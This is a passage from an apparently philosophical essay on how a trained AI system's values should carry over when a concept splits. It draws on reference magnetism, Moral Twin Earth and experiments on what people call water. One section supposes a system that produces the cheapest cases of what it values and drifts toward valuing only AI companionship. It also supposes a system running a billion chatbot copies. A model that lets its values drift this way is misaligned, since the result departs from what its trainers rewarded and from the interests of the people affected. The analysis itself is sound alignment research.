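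AI companions overtake text when 10 + 30*t* > 55 + 6*t*, or *t* > 1.875, so they are ahead by the end of the second year. The table also shows which kind of case leads under two other ways of counting: one that halves the weight of every case each year, and one that counts an in-person case three times as much as any other, as might be appropriate if the system's interests affected dominance.

| Year | In person | By text | AI companion | Leader by plain count | Leader if old cases fade | Leader if in-person cases count triple |
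|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 55 | 10 | Text | Text | In person |
| 1 | 39 | 61 | 40 | Text | AI companion | In person |
| 2 | 43 | 67 | 70 | AI companion | AI companion | In person |
| 5 | 55 | 85 | 160 | AI companion | AI companion | In person |
| 6 | 59 | 91 | 190 | AI companion | AI companion | AI companion |

The weights determine which subclass leads at first and whether AI companions take the lead in the first, second or sixth year. With plain counts, the lead in year 2 is only three cases out of 180, but under the exclusive version of the central-subclass rule, the leading subclass still inherits the entire value. The average value over the original training cases would then be 0.10 × 10 = 1, compared with 5.5 if text friendships had inherited it.

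If the system applies the rule only when the concept splits, what it values afterward depends on when the split happens. Two identical systems with identical experience would value different things if one learned to distinguish the kinds of friendship in year 1 and the other in year 2. If the system keeps reapplying the rule, its value could change again whenever a new subclass became dominant.

Evans's theory gives little support for choosing the inheriting subclass again when another cause becomes dominant. In his examples, reference drifts because people confuse two things, as the villagers confuse the hermit with Turnip. A system that can tell text friendships from AI companionship no longer has that confusion, and meeting more AI companions is no evidence that it valued them instead. The rule could move a value only after another cause has led by a wide margin for several years. This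 would prevent frequent reversals, but a steady trend would eventually pass any fixed threshold.

### A system that makes its own samples

So far, the system has not created any of the new cases. But a system that acts on its values also creates cases, and it will tend to create those that take the fewest resources. Suppose the friendship system has 50 hours a year, and that arranging an in-person friendship takes ten hours, a text friendship five and a friendship with an AI companion one. Before the split, the system values each friendship at 10, so it spends all its time on AI companions and adds 50 of these friendships in the first year. Their count rises from 10 to 60, ahead of 55 for text, even if no other cases appear.

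If the concept then splits, AI companionship inherits the whole value because it is the dominant subclass. The system has more reason than before to produce AI companionship and no reason to arrange any other kind. AI companionship was a minor part of what the trainers rewarded, and it became dominant only because AI companions were cheap, but it ends up as the whole of what the system values.

The obvious remedy is to leave out cases that the system caused, though this is difficult once it has many users. If it introduces a thousand people to AI companions and they recommend them to their friends, it is unclear whether the friends' cases count as its own doing. A stricter remedy is to count only the cases from before deployment. That breaks the loop, but it brings back the disadvantage of relying on early samples, because the system can no longer correct a training set that was unrepresentative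 from the start. (A network's internal representations may also shift as it learns, even if the mix of cases stays the same, but that is a different kind of drift.)

### Acacia and Drosophila

Biologists attach the name of each genus, a group of related species, to one member called the type species. If taxonomists divide the genus, the part containing the type species keeps the name. The type species needn't be typical, common or well known. This is close to an original-sample rule, with the useful difference that biologists agree on the sample in advance.

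The rule can produce inconvenient results. *Acacia* once had well over a thousand species, most of them Australian, but its type was a tree from Africa and Asia. When evidence accumulated that the genus should be divided, the ordinary rule would have kept the name for the type's much smaller group and required new names for the Australian wattles. Two botanists proposed giving *Acacia* an Australian type instead, mainly to reduce the number of name changes. A committee supported them, and the International Botanical Congress accepted the change in Vienna in 2005. Most votes there opposed it, but overturning the committee's recommendation required 60%. The dispute continued until the next congress, in Melbourne in 2011, let the decision stand. The African species that had been in *Acacia* now belong to other genera, mostly *Vachellia* and *Senegalia*.

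The type species of *Drosophila* is still *Drosophila funebris*, although the best-known member is *Drosophila melanogaster*, the fruit fly of genetics laboratories, which belongs to a different branch of the genus. If taxonomists split the genus between those branches, the laboratory fly would become *Sophophora melanogaster*. Some biologists therefore asked the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature to make it the type species, but the Commission refused in 2010. Most biologists have kept the genus undivided, so the fly still has its old name.

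If the dominant source of information decided who kept a name, *melanogaster* would have a stronger claim to *Drosophila* than the Australian acacias had to *Acacia*. Much of what we know about *Drosophila* comes from *melanogaster*, whereas the Australian acacias' claim rested mainly on their number. The institutions reached the opposite results. They may have been wrong in one or both cases, but at least they did not let a name move just because one group had become more prominent. Someone had to propose the change and defend it in public, and the proposal could fail.

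The consequences were also much smaller than they would be for a value, since only labels changed, as with "hound" and "dog". Botanists had to choose which genus kept the name because two plant genera can't share one, but a system can value two kinds of friendship at once.

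## Does the most natural subclass have a prior claim?

Someone who points at a diamond could mean the isotope, the element or the crystal, and neither the history of their concept nor a count of its causes settles which. According to reference magnetism, which is meant to settle such cases, when several candidates fit the way people use a term, the term refers to the most natural one. The philosopher David Lewis proposed this view in the 1980s to answer an argument by Putnam that, if sound, would leave every word without a definite reference.

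### Putnam's argument

Between 1977 and 1981, Putnam asked what connects words to things. Suppose the only requirement on that connection is that our whole theory of the world should come out true. Take a tiny theory with three claims: something is a cat, every cat is furry, and something isn't furry. Now take a world that contains only a cup, a spoon and a stone. All three claims are true there if "cat" and "furry" both apply to the cup and nothing else, even though the theory seems false of that world.

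The same trick works for a theory of any length, as long as it is consistent and the world contains enough things. We can imagine a situation in which the theory is true, pair each object in it with its own object in the real world, and let every word apply to the partners of the things it applied to in the imagined situation. The pattern is the same, so every sentence that was true is still true. A consistent theory could then be wrong only about how many things there are.

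An obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam called this "just more theory". If we add "cats cause our uses of 'cat'" to the theory, someone can reinterpret "cause" to make the new sentence true while "cat" still applies to the cup. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answered that this confuses two requirements. A causal theorist requires that cats really cause our uses of the word, not just that a sentence saying so be true on some interpretation.

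Many refactorings fit past rewards, which is a milder version of the same problem. Armstrong dealt with it by considering only refactorings that one can state simply. Lewis's solution is similar, but he thought that the world, rather than anyone's language, determines which classes are simple.

### Fit plus naturalness

Lewis first published his solution in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and developed it in *Putnam's Paradox*. He credited G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists without being one himself. Lewis held that most classes and objects are arbitrary jumbles, such as the one made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in one of his sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Few have boundaries that match objective similarities and differences, and those that do are more "eligible" as referents. Van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also titled *Putnam's Paradox*,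 called this position "anti-nominalism" because it treats classes as real and divides them into arbitrary and natural ones.

Eligibility is a matter of degree. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, metal things than green things, and green things than grue things. The fundamental physical properties, such as mass and charge, rank highest, and other classes rank lower the longer it takes to define them in those terms. A definition of "cat" in physical terms would be enormously long, but a definition of a random collection of objects would be even longer.

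People had words for cats and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks, so naturalness can't be all that determines what a word refers to. Lewis held that the correct interpretation best balances naturalness against making our theory true. He added that "the terms of trade are vague", so some words will not have a fully determinate reference.

Lewis gave no formula, but the simplest version of his idea is

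score(A) = fit(A) + *w* × naturalness(A),

where A is a candidate for what a term refers to and *w* is the weight on naturalness.

Suppose people have called 1,000 lumps "gold", and 30 of them were pyrite, or fool's gold. If a candidate's fit is the share of these uses it makes correct, "gold" scores 0.97 and "gold or fool's gold" scores 1. If its naturalness is 1 divided by the number of kinds in its definition, "gold" scores 1 and "gold or fool's gold" scores 0.5. When naturalness is given weight *w* and added to fit, the totals are 0.97 + *w* and 1 + 0.5*w*, so gold wins if *w* is above 0.06. If *w* is 0.05, the mixed class wins, and the 30 uses of "gold" for pyrite count as correct.

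The score can also break the tie between "gold" and "gold-197", which fit natural samples equally well. Defining gold takes one number (79 protons), while defining gold-197 takes two (79 protons and 118 neutrons). If naturalness depends on the length of the definition, any positive weight on naturalness favors the element. This agrees with chemists, who count gold-198 as gold.

### What happens when a concept splits

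The central-subclass rule compares only subclasses, but a magnetist also has to consider the undivided class. That class usually fits past rewards best, because it is what the system used to value. A subclass can inherit the value only if it is natural enough to make up for its poorer fit. By chemists' standards, carbon-12 is worse than carbon on both fit and naturalness, since it covers fewer of the old cases and takes longer to define. A magnetist then has reason not to restrict the value at all.

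In other cases the result depends on the weight. Suppose trainers use 1,000 labelled animals to teach a conservation system to protect "fish". They label 500 as fish, of which 480 have gills and 20 are whales or dolphins. The other 500, labelled not fish, are 400 land vertebrates, such as cows, and 100 invertebrates. At first the system takes "fish" to mean animals that swim with fins, which agrees with every label. Then it learns anatomy and separates the animals with gills from the whales and dolphins.

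"Fish with gills" agrees with 98% of the labels. A third candidate, "vertebrates", agrees with only 60%. It belongs on the list because many biologists group animals by ancestry, and lungfish are more closely related to cows than to salmon. Any complete branch of the family tree that includes sharks, salmon and lungfish therefore also includes cows, whales and people. The naturalness scores in the table are invented.

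| Measure of naturalness | Finned swimmers | Fish with gills | Vertebrates | Winner if *w* = 0.02 | Winner if *w* = 0.2 | Winner if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body shape | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Finned swimmers | Finned swimmers | Finned swimmers |
| Physiology | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Finned swimmers | Fish with gills | Fish with gills |
| Ancestry | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Finned swimmers | Fish with gills | Vertebrates |

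If the system gives naturalness little weight, it selects the undivided class on every measure of naturalness, and whales keep their protection. If the weight is higher and the system measures naturalness by physiology, whales lose it. If the weight is higher still and the system measures by ancestry, whales are protected again and cows are protected for the first time, even though the trainers labelled 400 land vertebrates as not fish. Naturalness can therefore narrow, preserve or extend a value, and studying fish more closely won't reveal the right weight.

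The most natural class may also be a combination of subclasses. A sociologist might group friendship in person with friendship by text and treat AI companionship as something else, because the first two are ties between two people who can rely on each other. A psychologist who studies loneliness might group all three by their effect on one person. Neither classification singles out friendship in person.

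Lewis measures a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in terms of fundamental physics, which is little help here because nobody can write such definitions for fish or friendship. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, discusses three alternatives. One allows some large-scale properties to be highly natural in their own right, however long their physical definitions. Another takes comparisons of naturalness as basic instead of deriving them from definitions. The third, "parochial eligibility", measures simplicity by the standards of a particular language or set of concepts.

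A parochial measure is the easiest for an AI system to compute, but it changes when the system's concepts do. Before the split, "fish" may be a single basic concept and therefore as simple as possible. Afterward, the same class may be "fish with gills, or whales and dolphins", which is more complex, so its score falls merely because the system has learned to describe it in more detail. An objective measure avoids this problem, but a system has no direct access to one. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, would help if it were true.

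### Does naturalness overrule us or break ties?

Choosing a weight would still leave open why naturalness affects reference. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, distinguishes two answers. According to strong reference magnetism, which he attributes to Lewis, naturalness helps fix a word's reference regardless of what its users think or intend. According to weak reference magnetism, naturalness matters only because the word's users already have it in mind. For example, they might use "electron" to mean "the relatively natural thing that plays such-and-such a role in physics".

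Chalmers gives two reasons to prefer the weak version. First, naturalness matters much more for some words than for others. It seems to constrain what "mass" refers to, but it can't constrain "weight" as tightly, or "weight" would presumably refer to mass. It constrains "Canberra" even less. Second, these differences match people's attitudes, since we expect mass to be a natural quantity but don't expect a city's boundaries to be natural. If naturalness worked independently of our attitudes, the match would be a coincidence.

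His other reason is that the evidence for magnetism comes from the judgements of ordinary speakers. We know that "gold" excludes fool's gold because people who learn the difference say so. Lewis used similar evidence to argue that causes matter to reference only when they are part of what speakers have in mind. Chalmers thinks Lewis should have drawn the same conclusion about naturalness.

A magnetist might reply that naturalness can clearly override fit, as it does with gold. Chalmers answers by distinguishing thin fit, which leaves out what speakers think about naturalness, from thick fit, which includes it. "Gold or fool's gold" may have the better thin fit because it covers every lump people have called gold. But people also believe that gold is a single natural substance, so "gold" has the better thick fit. The test is therefore whether naturalness can ever override thick fit, which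 would mean overruling the judgement of speakers who know all the relevant facts and have thought about them carefully.

If naturalness can override how people use a word, the consequences are bizarre. Everyone takes "Europe" to refer to an area with a very irregular outline. A rectangle would be simpler, so perhaps "Europe" really refers to a rectangle and most of our beliefs about its borders are false. Chalmers, who tentatively credits the Europe example to John Hawthorne, also asks whether naturalness could override a stipulation, such as defining "glubs" as octagonal tables. If so, nobody could be sure that a word they introduced meant what they intended. If not, naturalness doesn't govern all words, and its influence seems to depend on how people have chosen to use each one.

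But if naturalness never overrules informed judgement, the strong version has little left to explain. A magnetist could say that naturalness fixes reference both through people's intentions and independently of them, but then it is unclear why anyone should believe in the independent influence. It is better to say that naturalness only breaks ties left by people's judgements. Chalmers replies that naturalness might then need to fix the reference of only one word, "natural", since people's theories could use that word to fix the reference of the others. He finds this picture "aesthetically pleasing" but odd, and would rather look for an alternative.

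Chalmers's test is easy to apply to values. We could tell the trainers of the conservation system that whales have lungs and give birth to live young, and ask whether they still want it to protect whales. They would almost certainly say yes. Strong magnetism with a suitable weight implies that they valued only fish with gills, whatever they say now. On the weak version, they valued a natural biological class only if they intended to, and their answer suggests they didn't.

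A buyer of gold rings might give a different answer about brass, because many buyers intend to get one particular metal. Weak magnetism therefore supports giving the whole value to a natural subclass in some cases, but the system has to learn which cases these are from people or from its own reflective judgements.

### Secret meanings

Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar objection. In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz, 2006), he imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of an administration form a much more natural class than the members plus a number, so under magnetism "poiu" could refer to the members alone without anyone knowing it. Schwarz thinks a sentence can't secretly mean one thing if a community uses it to communicate another and everyone expects this.

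A will that leaves money to "retired nurses and my old chess club" works the same way. Retired nurses may be a more natural class than the two groups together, but that gives the executors no reason to exclude the chess club.

Schwarz also discusses a common story in which people had always used "fish" for a particular biological kind, so scientists could discover that whales had never belonged to it. He doesn't believe the story, but he argues that it wouldn't support magnetism even if true, because the speakers could have meant "member of the most natural class that includes these examples". "Bachelor" doesn't work this way, since nobody expects to find that some unmarried men lack the hidden nature of true bachelors. "Natural" also covers several standards, because some words pick out chemical kinds and others biological or social ones.

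Schwarz even doubts that Lewis accepted reference magnetism. Lewis had worked out most of his theory of language before he came to believe in objective naturalness in about 1983, and he thought that linguistic conventions give sentences their meaning. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, treats the replies to Putnam as Lewis's most detailed response to the problem of how thoughts can be about things. Schwarz finds this incredible, since it would contradict what Lewis wrote before and after. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz later replied to two philosophers who had defended the usual reading. He argued that in their version naturalness only breaks ties between grammars that give every sentence the same truth conditions, and asked what problem that would solve.

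The dispute matters here because Schwarz agrees that Lewis used naturalness to interpret people's desires. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. Her behaviour would make equal sense if she wanted a saucer of mud and believed that ordering mushroom soup would get her one. It would also make sense if she wanted mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Naturalness counts against the kangaroo soup, which is a strange and complicated thing to want, but not against the mud, because a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of soup. An interpreter has to assume that people have roughly normal desires to exclude the mud. Schwarz suspects that this assumption would also exclude the kangaroo soup, in which case naturalness may not be needed.

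The best defence of magnetism uses naturalness only where there is no informed judgement to overrule. Chalmers accepts a limited version of this, which he calls intermediate reference magnetism. He uses Kripke's example of "quaddition", which agrees with addition for small numbers but gives 5 for larger ones. Someone who mistakenly answers "5" to 65 + 78 still means addition by "plus", perhaps partly because addition is so much more natural than quaddition. Chalmers allows naturalness to correct irrational judgements in this way and to settle cases that a person's dispositions leave open.

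A trained system has many such cases, because its rewards cover only a finite number of situations. Something has to exclude goals such as "protect fish until 2040 and beetles after that", and a preference for natural classes does this well. But it is less useful for choosing between subclasses, which are often about equally natural. Lewis saw this problem in the philosopher W. V. Quine's question of how we know that a foreign word means "rabbit" and not "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage of a rabbit". Lewis admitted that these alternatives are only slightly less eligible as meanings than rabbits, if at all.

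### Moral Twin Earth

Naturalness might have a larger role for the concept of goodness itself. The main argument for this comes from a thought experiment that Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons introduced in the early 1990s against Richard Boyd, who had extended the causal theory of reference to moral terms. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* discusses this kind of view, on which "good" could refer to a natural property the way "water" refers to H₂O.

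Horgan and Timmons imagine that people's use of moral words on Earth is causally linked to a consequentialist property, which depends only on how good an action's results are. On Moral Twin Earth, people use the same words to praise, blame and decide what to do, but their usage is linked to a Kantian property, which depends on duties that good results can't override. Suppose someone makes several strangers happier by breaking a promise. People on Earth call this right, and people on Moral Twin Earth call it wrong.

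If the causal theory is correct, what both groups say is true, because "right" refers to different properties on the two planets. Yet the two groups seem to disagree. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) contrasts this with Putnam's water example, where we conclude that people on the two planets are merely talking about different liquids. Horgan and Timmons think they can construct a similar case against any theory on which natural facts fix the reference of moral terms.

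This is a problem for any rule that uses samples or dominant causes to determine what a moral value is about. If "good" splits into the consequentialist and Kantian properties, then under such a rule a different property would inherit the value on each planet, and the dispute between the planets would count as a misunderstanding.

The argument works only if we share the reaction that the two groups disagree. Horgan and Timmons defend this reaction in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk it. Wisdom (2021) observed in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* that nobody had tried to test the argument's core assumption in nearly 30 years of replies.

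Magnetists accept the reaction and try to explain it. Suppose usage on Earth fits the consequentialist property at 0.95 and the Kantian one at 0.80, while usage on Moral Twin Earth fits them at 0.80 and 0.95. Suppose the consequentialist property also has a naturalness of 0.9 and the Kantian one 0.4. "Right" on Earth then refers to the consequentialist property whatever weight *w* naturalness is given. On Moral Twin Earth, the totals are 0.80 + 0.9*w* and 0.95 + 0.4*w*, so "right" refers to the consequentialist property there too if *w* is above 0.3. Both communities are then talking about the same property, and the people of Moral Twin Earth are often mistaken about it. If the two properties were equally natural, no weight would give the communities a shared reference.

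Mark van Roojen proposed a reply of this kind in 2006. He made naturalness relative to a field of study, so a property can be a magnet for moral terms if it is natural by the standards of ethics, even if physicists have no use for it. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson developed the idea in 2016. They argue that moral terms keep their reference when usage varies, while many descriptive terms don't, and that realists should explain both facts with one theory. If a community applied "red" to a slightly different range of shades, for example, it would probably mean something slightly different, because no range of shades is much more natural than its neighbours. "Wrong" would be more stable if a highly natural moral property lay near both communities' usage. In *The Eligibility of Ethical Naturalism*, Edwards applies Lewis's notion of eligibility to two forms of ethical naturalism and concludes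 that it can help modified versions of both.

All these replies require some moral property to be highly natural and clearly more natural than its rivals. It is hard to see how any moral property could be so on Lewis's measure, since defining rightness in the terms of physics would take an extraordinarily long definition. Magnetists can instead treat rightness as a basic division in reality, but many philosophers don't believe such a division exists. Van Roojen's version assumes less, but it is open to a new Twin Earth case in which people on Moral Twin Earth have their own field of ethics with its own standards. The Kantian property may be the most natural one by those standards.

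Moral magnetism also seems to overrule informed judgement, as the rectangular Europe did. The people of Moral Twin Earth could know every scientific fact, think carefully and still call the broken promise wrong. A magnetist can reply that most of us accept that an entire society could be mistaken about right and wrong, whereas nobody thinks that about the borders of Europe. This is a good reply, but it supports weak magnetism, because it suggests that people already intend "right" to refer to something beyond their own practices.

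Magnetism may not be the only way to explain shared reference either. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, derives the stable reference of "wrong" from a theory of interpretation together with assumptions about what is in fact wrong. Roughly, the correct interpretation of people's thoughts is the one that makes them most reasonable. People who avoid whatever they call "wrong" and blame others for doing it are more reasonable if the word refers to what really is wrong. A system couldn't use this method to discover which subclass of "good" to value, because the answer is one of the method's premises.

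Even if one moral property were more natural, people would still have to decide whether to follow it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows what is right in each planet's sense of the word but still has to decide which kind of rightness to act on. Learning that one is more natural wouldn't settle this, because the visitor could ask why naturalness should guide action, and the people of Moral Twin Earth might have their own counterpart of that "should".

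## Why should a value follow typicality or reference at all?

The visitor's gap between knowing what a word refers to and deciding what to pursue opens for any concept that splits. Suppose one of the three grounds succeeds completely, and everyone agrees that S is the most typical part of the old concept C, or the part that C referred to, or the most natural part. The argument for the exclusive version of the rule is then:

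1. The system valued C.
2. The central subclass of C is S.
3. So the system should now value S and nothing else in C.

The conclusion needs another premise, that the system valued whatever is at the centre of C and not some feature that members of other subclasses also have. Typicality, causal history and naturalness are facts about a concept, while this premise is about why the system valued the things that fell under it.

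### Water to drink and water to react

Suppose a thirsty person and a chemist both value water, the first to drink and the second as a reagent, a substance that takes part in a reaction. They speak the same language, so their word "water" presumably refers to the same stuff. Someone then offers them XYZ, the look-alike for water from Putnam's Twin Earth. If tests have shown that XYZ is safe and hydrates people just as well, the thirsty person can drink it and lose nothing. The chemist can't use it, because the reaction needs hydrogen and oxygen, which XYZ doesn't contain.

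| Liquid | Is it water? | Good for drinking? | Good as a reagent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seawater | Yes | No | Only after purification |
| Pure heavy water | Yes, according to chemists | Not for long | Not in place of ordinary water |
| Tea | No | Yes | No |
| XYZ, after safety tests | Disputed | Yes | No |

The drinker's value leaves out seawater, which is water, and covers tea, which isn't, so no subclass of water matches it.

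One could answer that the drinker never valued water, only having something to drink, and that the central-subclass rule is for people who value a kind of thing for its own sake, like the buyer who wants a ring of real gold. That restriction is fair, but it means we have to find out which sort of value we are dealing with before applying the rule. We can ask a person which it is. With a trained system, we may not be able to tell from the rewards, because every rewarded sample may have been both H₂O and drinkable.

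Even in people, concern doesn't follow reference automatically. Arbital suggests that human desires attach to the brain's ways of representing things. We represent other people partly through empathy, and our concern for them is tied to that representation. Someone who pictures a configuration of atoms feels no such concern, even if those atoms make up a person they love.

A drinker does have one good reason to care about composition, because two substances can behave alike in every situation so far and differently in the next one. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, imagines that we already wash in XYZ and drink it, but that nobody has ever injected it. If badly dehydrated, Martí wouldn't accept an XYZ saline drip without more research. Martí also wouldn't order a synthetic "rice" with the wrong genes for a friend who is allergic to most foods but can eat rice.

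This reason depends on what composition predicts. The reason would disappear if trials showed that the drip was safe, even though XYZ would still not be H₂O. So finding out that a subclass differs in kind is a good reason to test it, and sometimes to wait, but not to treat it as permanently worthless. Where hidden differences don't affect what people want from a thing, they may not matter. Martí notes that jadeite and nephrite are mainly ornamental, so everyday speakers may not need separate words for them.

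People can also refuse to let a value follow a kind even when the composition is right. Modern plants can turn wastewater into drinking water, but many people resist the idea, and opponents call it "toilet to tap". *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water* (Rozin, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports two surveys, one of more than 2,000 Americans, and traces this resistance largely to psychology. The opponents may be unreasonable, but they needn't be confused about reference, since they can agree that the liquid is water and still not want to drink it.

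### Why this relation and not a similar one?

The philosopher Stephen Stich raised a related problem about belief in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). Most of us would say that we want our beliefs to be true. Whether a belief is true depends on what its terms refer to, and causal theories say that reference depends on a particular kind of causal chain between thoughts and things. We pick out this kind of chain from many similar ones by intuition. If we had grown up with slightly different intuitions, we might have used a slightly different relation, reference*, and then we would have wanted our beliefs to be true*.

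Stich asked why anyone should prefer true beliefs to true* ones, which are defined by a relation other than reference. The fact that we happen to call one relation "reference" is a weak reason to prefer it. True beliefs aren't always more useful, either. In one of his examples, a man correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes, but would have missed it and lived if he had got the time wrong.

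The question also applies to values. Let "water" refer to H₂O, and let it refer* to anything that does what H₂O does when people drink it. Suppose philosophers proved that English speakers' word refers to H₂O. They would have explained something about English, but they wouldn't have given a thirsty person a reason to reject XYZ, which does the same thing when people drink it. Likewise, a proof that reference follows the dominant cause, or the most natural candidate, wouldn't show why a value should follow reference.

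The usual defence of true beliefs is that they are useful in general, even if they sometimes lead to bad outcomes, such as boarding the wrong plane. That defence helps less here, because we can't say whether it is useful for a value to follow reference until we know what the value is for.

Reference matters when people depend on each other's words. If you promise someone a gold ring, you owe them what "gold" means in the language you share, even if they would never notice that the ring was brass. Similarly, users can reasonably expect a system that follows instructions to use words as they do. You are still bound by a promise made in the language people actually speak, even though, as Stich could rightly point out, reference* would work just as well if everybody relied on it. Evidence that ordinary speakers don't share a single standard would weaken this defence.

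### What people call water

Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, tested whether people call a liquid water because they think it contains H₂O. In four experiments with 159 undergraduates, she looked at liquids that people call water and similar ones that they don't. If H₂O were the standard, the students should have thought that the liquids called water contained more of it. They did on average, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. The students estimated that tea was 91% H₂O and salt water 83%. They also thought that most of the liquids not called water were mainly H₂O.

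Other students rated how typical each kind of water was, how central it was to human life and how often they came across it. Typicality followed centrality more closely than H₂O content. Similarity ratings suggested that a liquid's use, location and source also affect whether people consider it water, so they may judge the contents of a pond and a teapot differently even if both hold equally pure H₂O.

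Malt still left a role for composition. Students' judgments of whether sentences about these liquids were acceptable suggested that "water" has a strict sense that matches pure H₂O and a looser sense that covers mixtures.

The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea really is water, and that we call it "tea" because the name is more informative. She may be right, but if so, the names people use are an unreliable guide to what they think things are. A system that learned the concept from human labels would then have no direct way to recover the reference that the central-subclass rule needs.

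Three decades later, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated much of the study with Italian laypeople and chemists. Between 22 and 23 people in each group estimated the H₂O in each list of liquids. The laypeople's average was 69% for kinds of water and 51% for other liquids, while the chemists' averages were 96% and 68%. (The other liquids actually contained about 76% on average.)

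Both laypeople and chemists rated a kind of water as more typical if it was more central to human life (correlations of 0.87 and 0.80). Unlike Malt, the researchers found no significant correlation between typicality and estimated H₂O. For the chemists alone, adding those estimates to centrality slightly increased the explained variation in typicality, from 65% to 67%. Chemists were also more willing than laypeople to agree that something they accepted as a type of water was "only partly water".

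This helps the typicality version of the rule a little, because the waters people find most typical tend to be the ones that matter in their lives. But it makes typicality depend on use. If a system already has information about which liquids matter to people and what for, it doesn't need the typicality score.

### Water in one sense but not in another

Malt used only real liquid mixtures and so couldn't fully separate what a liquid does from what it is. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, separated the two with three imaginary look-alikes, of water, gold and tigers, each with the wrong underlying nature. Participants chose between three statements: that the thing was a member of the kind, that it wasn't, or that it was a member in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, not truly one.

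The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who got both comprehension questions right. The table shows the choices of those who read about a look-alike.

| Look-alike | Member in one sense only | Member | Not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter gave Putnam's answer about water. Other participants read about a liquid that had neither the composition nor the appearance of water, and 81% of them said it simply wasn't water.

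Some people may have chosen the middle option just because they were unsure. In a second experiment, 182 people therefore rated their agreement with each half of that statement separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. For the look-alikes, average agreement was 4.73 that there was a sense in which the thing was a member, and 4.39 that there was a sense in which it wasn't. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4, so Tobia and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate.

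Their next experiment comes closest to the question about values. They told some of 456 participants that a university had to provide water for a practical science test, and others that a town required approval for home pools of water. Participants were more inclined to count the look-alike as water under the town's rule than under the university's. This makes sense if they considered each rule's purpose, since a child can drown in XYZ too. The same difference appeared when 150 people online and 193 graduate students judged whether genetically modified fish were salmon, in scenarios set in either a laboratory or a farmers' market.

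Later results are more mixed. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) found in three experiments that people treat both appearance and underlying nature as central. But *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) put similar stories to 600 participants, using three types of question, and their answers fitted the view that underlying nature is the only standard. They didn't support the idea that natural kind terms have two extensions.

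Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, tried to study how people use words instead of asking for their opinions about reference. Martí reports that participants who could choose between a statement based on underlying nature and one based on description divided almost evenly, and that most of those who saw only one of the statements accepted it, whichever it was. Participants may hold both standards, or they may tend to agree with whatever they read.

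In a 2023 follow-up, Devitt and Porter found no sign that context determines which standard people use. They compared "rice" with "Rio de Janeiro Myrtle", a plant name of little practical interest. People applied the plant name according to underlying nature in both scientific and practical settings, but they applied "rice" sometimes by underlying nature and sometimes by description. Answers based on description were, if anything, more common in the scientific setting. So there is fairly good evidence that people have two standards, despite one large contrary study, but weaker evidence that context selects between them.

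All these experiments asked what people would call something, not what they would want. In one story from the follow-up, a chef serves the synthetic seed as rice, and participants were asked whether it is rice. Several thought the question was whether the chef had acted properly, so Devitt and Porter added a phrase telling readers to leave that aside. Evidently, someone can wonder whether a dish should be served without first deciding what to call it.

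### Who loses protection?

A mistake about water usually does little harm. The same rule is more dangerous when it applies to a concept such as "person", because the value it assigns is protection. A typical person is perhaps a healthy adult who can talk. A newborn baby or someone with advanced dementia is less typical but just as much a person. If a system valued persons, split the concept and kept valuing only the most typical subclass, it would stop protecting these people. They are also the ones who need protection most, since healthy adults can usually speak up for themselves.

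Scoring by share of the training cases doesn't remove the problem, since a minority could lose protection just for being a minority. Scoring by naturalness might favor the human species, which would keep the baby protected, but it would also settle every question about other animals without considering what their lives are like.

Arbital compares chimpanzees with carbon-14. A diamond-making agent can see that carbon-14 forms the same bonds as other carbon, and we can see that a chimpanzee's brain is built much like ours, but with a smaller frontal cortex. Chimpanzees can reason about means and ends and have some empathy, but they lack recursive language, the ability to build phrases inside other phrases without limit. These facts don't settle how much to care about chimpanzees, even if nobody disputes them.

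People mostly formed the concept of a person by dealing with whole human minds, so they didn't need to say which parts of a mind mattered. Anyone who defines a person by those parts does need to say, and each choice protects different individuals. If a person must have recursive language, chimpanzees are excluded, but so are babies. If reasoning and empathy are enough, chimpanzees may qualify while newborn babies still don't. If a brain with a certain general structure is enough, both qualify. Nobody should choose between these definitions without checking who each one includes. Arbital argues that whoever redraws the category is already answering the question of value, even if they think they are only tidying up a definition.

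The comparison isn't exact. The diamond-maker's old goal had always rewarded carbon-14 atoms, whereas most people never gave chimpanzees the protection they gave each other. Leaving chimpanzees out would therefore make an open question look settled, rather than take away something the old value clearly granted.

### The case for starting narrow

A narrow rule, which has a system protect or promote only the clearest cases, lets users predict fairly well what the system will do. A broad rule might extend "person" to companies, characters in novels or any program that outputs "I have feelings". The results could be serious if the system can easily make new cases. For example, a system that counted a simple chatbot as a person could run a billion copies and let their interests outweigh everyone else's. Adding a case to a short list is also often easier than removing one that people have started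 to depend on.

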